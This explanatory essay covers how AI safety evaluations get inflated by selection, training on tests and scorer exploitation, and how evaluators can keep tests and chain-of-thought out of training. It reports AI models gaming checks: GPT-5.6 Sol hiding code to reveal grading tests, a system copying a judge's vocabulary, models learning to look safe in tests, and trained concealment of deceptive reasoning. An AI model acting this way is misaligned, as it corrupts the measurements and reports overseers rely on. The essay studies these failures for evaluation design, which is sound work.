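During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may test several before choosing one to release. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true rate of harmful replies, and each measured rate has an independent standard error of 0.6 points. If the developer picks the one with the lowest measured rate, it will look safer than it is by an average of

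$$\kappa_{10}\times SE \approx 1.54\times 0.6 \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

Here $\kappa_{10}$ is the expected value of the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. If all ten checkpoints were really 1 point worse than the baseline, the chosen one would appear only about 0.1 points worse. Its chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin would be about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a checkpoint chosen at random.

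Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give $\kappa$ as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16, so the exaggeration in this example would be 0.6 and 1.1 points respectively. The exaggeration is smaller when all the candidates answer the same prompts, because an easy set of prompts raises all their scores and doesn't affect which one wins. In Hu and Tang's experiments, between 44% and 60% of the noise variance was specific to one candidate. With the rest shared, the exaggeration for ten checkpoints would be 0.6 to 0.7 points.

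Selection can still be worthwhile if the checkpoints differ. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of their true rates and $e$ the standard error of each measurement. The share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is then

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If $s$ is 0.3 points and $e$ is 0.6, the best of ten will look about 1 point safer than average but is really about 0.2 points safer. The developer was right to pick it, but reporting its score as a fair estimate would be a mistake.

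Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it on public rankings of language models. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models on each set, and compared the winner's score on that set with its score on the whole benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to match the full number of tasks.

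On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

To check the correction, they ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The top-ranked models' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Keeping the tasks secret wouldn't have helped, because a model can get lucky on secret prompts too.

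The exaggeration can grow when a system makes repeated changes and keeps those that score better. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of items, the same set every round. They estimated true accuracy on another 600 items that were not used to choose rewrites.

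After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements. When the selection set had only 16 items, the final score was between 13 and 20 points higher than accuracy on the unused items. A set of 256 items reduced that gap to between 1 and 5 points. In theory, such a system could get steadily worse while every accepted change appeared to be an improvement. Hu and Tang saw this in exploratory runs but not in their larger preregistered study, so the decline isn't inevitable.

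### Training towards the test

Training can do more than selection because it can make a rare behaviour common. If a model exploits a fault in the scorer in one reply out of 1,000, the best of ten replies has only about a 1% chance of containing that trick. But if training rewards the trick whenever it appears, the model may come to use it routinely.

In the crudest case, a developer trains the model on the test's own prompts, with an ideal reply to each. A good score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers. The case is harder to judge when a developer notices that a model fails on fraud prompts and writes thousands of similar examples to train it on. This may teach the model to refuse fraud in general, or only requests worded like those in the test. If the developer also writes the test prompts in the same style as the training examples, the test can't distinguish the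 two outcomes.

Fresh prompts can reveal part of the difference. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaces the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark with new ones that a language model writes and revises. The same judge scored 14 models on both sets, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive reply and 0 for full compliance. On the English prompts, DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 0.69 to 0.49 and Kimi K2 from 0.81 to 0.62, which moved Kimi K2 from fourth place to ninth. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed, at 0.90 and 0.91.

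The models whose scores fell furthest may have trained on the old prompts or similar ones. But the new prompts are also more realistic, and some appeal to authority to pressure the model into complying, so weaker models' scores might have fallen just as far without such training. Evaluators could distinguish between these explanations by testing models finished before the old prompts appeared. Those models could not have trained on the old prompts, so any drop in their scores would have to come from harder prompts or chance.

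A model may learn to do well on safety tests without seeing any test prompts. Heidari and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on artificial documents about how evaluations are designed. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks without saying they might be in a test. They may have learned what evaluators look for and applied it only in tests, or they may have become more careful everywhere.

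Patterns across items offer another clue. In human exams, a candidate who fails easy questions but passes hard ones may have cheated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for similarly improbable patterns in models they had told to be extremely cautious only in the model's weakest category of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. Their statistic caught at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. Training a model only on the categories it fails might produce a similar pattern. But if the training made the model more cautious on every test item, the pattern would look normal and evaluators would need other evidence, such as the model's earlier scores.

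### Exploiting the scorer

A model can also raise its score through a fault in the scoring. Wahi describes a system that looked for defects and explained its findings, and a judge model that assessed the explanations. An automatic change to the system's instructions made it copy the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

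More capable models can themselves look for faults in the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training optimizes too hard for an imperfect score. It left out deliberate manipulation because models at the time were not powerful enough for it, and warned that its results might no longer hold once models were.

By June 2026 this had become a practical problem. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task did not allow. In one case the model hid code in an interim submission to reveal the tests that would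 decide its score. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given, as the estimate is far beyond the reliable range |

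Running more tasks would narrow the intervals but would not resolve how to count the cheating. Counting it as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with software skills it may not have, though finding a way to cheat also takes skill. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

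If the harm is a model breaking rules, cheating is the most useful result of the test. A coding agent that tampers with a test to pass it might do the same to a customer's tests and leave the bug in place. Evaluators should report how often the model cheats as a separate endpoint, whatever they decide about the time horizon.

Adapting to measurement can itself do damage. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face that July seemed mainly to want to understand how an evaluation scored them.

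### Tests kept out of training

A final test on separate prompts removes, on average, the effect of luck on the winner's score, as long as developers keep those prompts out of both training and selection. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on teaching models to understand implied meaning, follows a similar rule. It selects checkpoints using a set that shares no items with the training data or the final benchmarks, and reports results on those benchmarks.

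The selection set in *PragReST* uses the same judge and scoring rule as training. New items protect against luck and memorised answers, but if training has taught the model to exploit the judge, the same exploit will work on them too. To detect that, evaluators need a different judge, such as relevant human experts or a model that makes different mistakes.

| Final test | Removes the winner's luck? | Reveals memorised prompts? | Reveals exploitation of the judge? |
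|---|---|---|---|
| New replies to the same prompts, same judge | Only luck from random word choice and judging | No | No |
| New prompts, same judge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same replies, different judge | Only luck from the first judge's errors | No | Yes, if the judges have different weaknesses |
| New prompts, different judge | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the judges have different weaknesses |

The developer can use a final test only once. Repeated use turns it into another selection set, even if the developer never sees the prompts, because the developer learns something from each verdict about which versions pass.

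The final test also has to be large enough. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing on 64 unused items removed the average exaggeration, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 36 times as many items, or about 2,300.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, chosen one at a time according to the model's earlier answers, were enough to recover a model's full score on several safety benchmarks, reducing the cost by 97% to 99%. An evaluator could use a few dozen such items to check whether a model does much worse on unused prompts than on public ones, but it would be unwise to use so few to enforce a 1-point margin. Estimating how difficult the items are also requires giving them to many other models first, which makes the items harder to keep secret.

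### Withholding the chain of thought from training

A developer can also keep some kinds of evidence out of training. METR credits OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, to reduce the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. A developer can do this by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that set the model's rewards, while still letting monitors read it.

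In an invented example, a model tries to deceive users in 100 of 10,000 tasks, and its reasoning reveals 80 of these attempts. Staff stop those 80, so 20 deceptions reach users. The developer then trains the model with a penalty whenever its reasoning reveals deception. Afterwards, the model tries to deceive users in only 60 of 10,000 tasks, but its reasoning reveals only six of these attempts. Although the model attempts fewer deceptions and detected attempts have fallen by more than 90%, the number of deceptions that reach users has risen from 20 to 54.

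Leaving the reasoning out of the reward reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Training that rewards innocent-looking answers may also make the reasoning look more innocent, since the same model writes both. Evaluators therefore can't assume the reasoning is candid just because no grader has read it.

METR found overt misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, including cheating and concealment, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported it. It added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. This concern can be tested, even though both many faults and few would be worrying, because someone with enough access could check what caused the fall. If the developer repaired a training task that had rewarded cheating, the fall is probably real, but it is weak evidence of better behaviour if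 the developer penalised every case that its monitor caught.

### Evaluators independent of the developer

METR argues that nobody can check this in an ordinary evaluation before release, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company. They could search records of the model's behaviour during training for signs of trouble, and keep monitoring the model once people use it.

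Anthropic's own checks may not be enough. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the company reviews training environments that might encourage a model to seek power, but says it has not quantified how well this process works. Some problematic environments went unnoticed until training had begun.

Independent evaluators have less reason to welcome a lucky result, and they can keep their prompts secret from the people who train the model. But the terms of their access can limit their independence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

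Using an outside evaluator doesn't prevent selection either. A developer could send the evaluator ten checkpoints and release the one with the best result. That result would exaggerate the checkpoint's safety, just as it would if the developer had selected on an internal test. Evaluators can limit this by agreeing in advance how many checkpoints they will test and publishing all the results.

### Does an unused measure waste information?

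Developers might object that a withheld test contains the information they need to make the model safer. If 3,000 unused prompts reveal a weakness in medical advice, patients may suffer while the developer protects the test. The chain of thought is especially valuable because it may show why a model misbehaved.

Hu and Tang's experiments suggest that some of this disadvantage is real. They tried a rule that chose a rewrite on half of the selection items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this rule did not produce better instructions than keeping whatever scored best on all the items. Holding items back can make a developer's claims more accurate without making the product better. The added accuracy still justifies holding items back when the claim determines whether millions of people receive an update.

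Developers can also learn from evidence without turning it into a reward. If a model's reasoning shows that it cheats because one training task has a faulty scorer, they can repair the scorer. The monitor remains useful because training hasn't rewarded the model for evading it. Developers who keep trying repairs until the monitor stops flagging cheating may still choose one that only hides the problem. But choosing among a handful of repairs gives the model far fewer chances to learn concealment than penalising it thousands of times during training.

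A developer can train on one set of prompts and keep a separate set for testing. If the rate of harmful replies falls from 4% to 2% on the training prompts but from 4% to 3.5% on the test prompts, only a quarter of the improvement has carried over. The developer could not have discovered this without the test prompts.

When a withheld test reveals a serious danger, such as a model giving working instructions for a poison, the developer should fix it, even if that means training on the prompts that exposed it. Evaluators can then write new prompts to check whether the fix generalizes. They can't replace the chain of thought in the same way. If training teaches a model to hide its intentions there, it will hide them on new prompts too. Developers therefore have more reason to keep the chain of thought out of training than to keep any particular set of prompts out.
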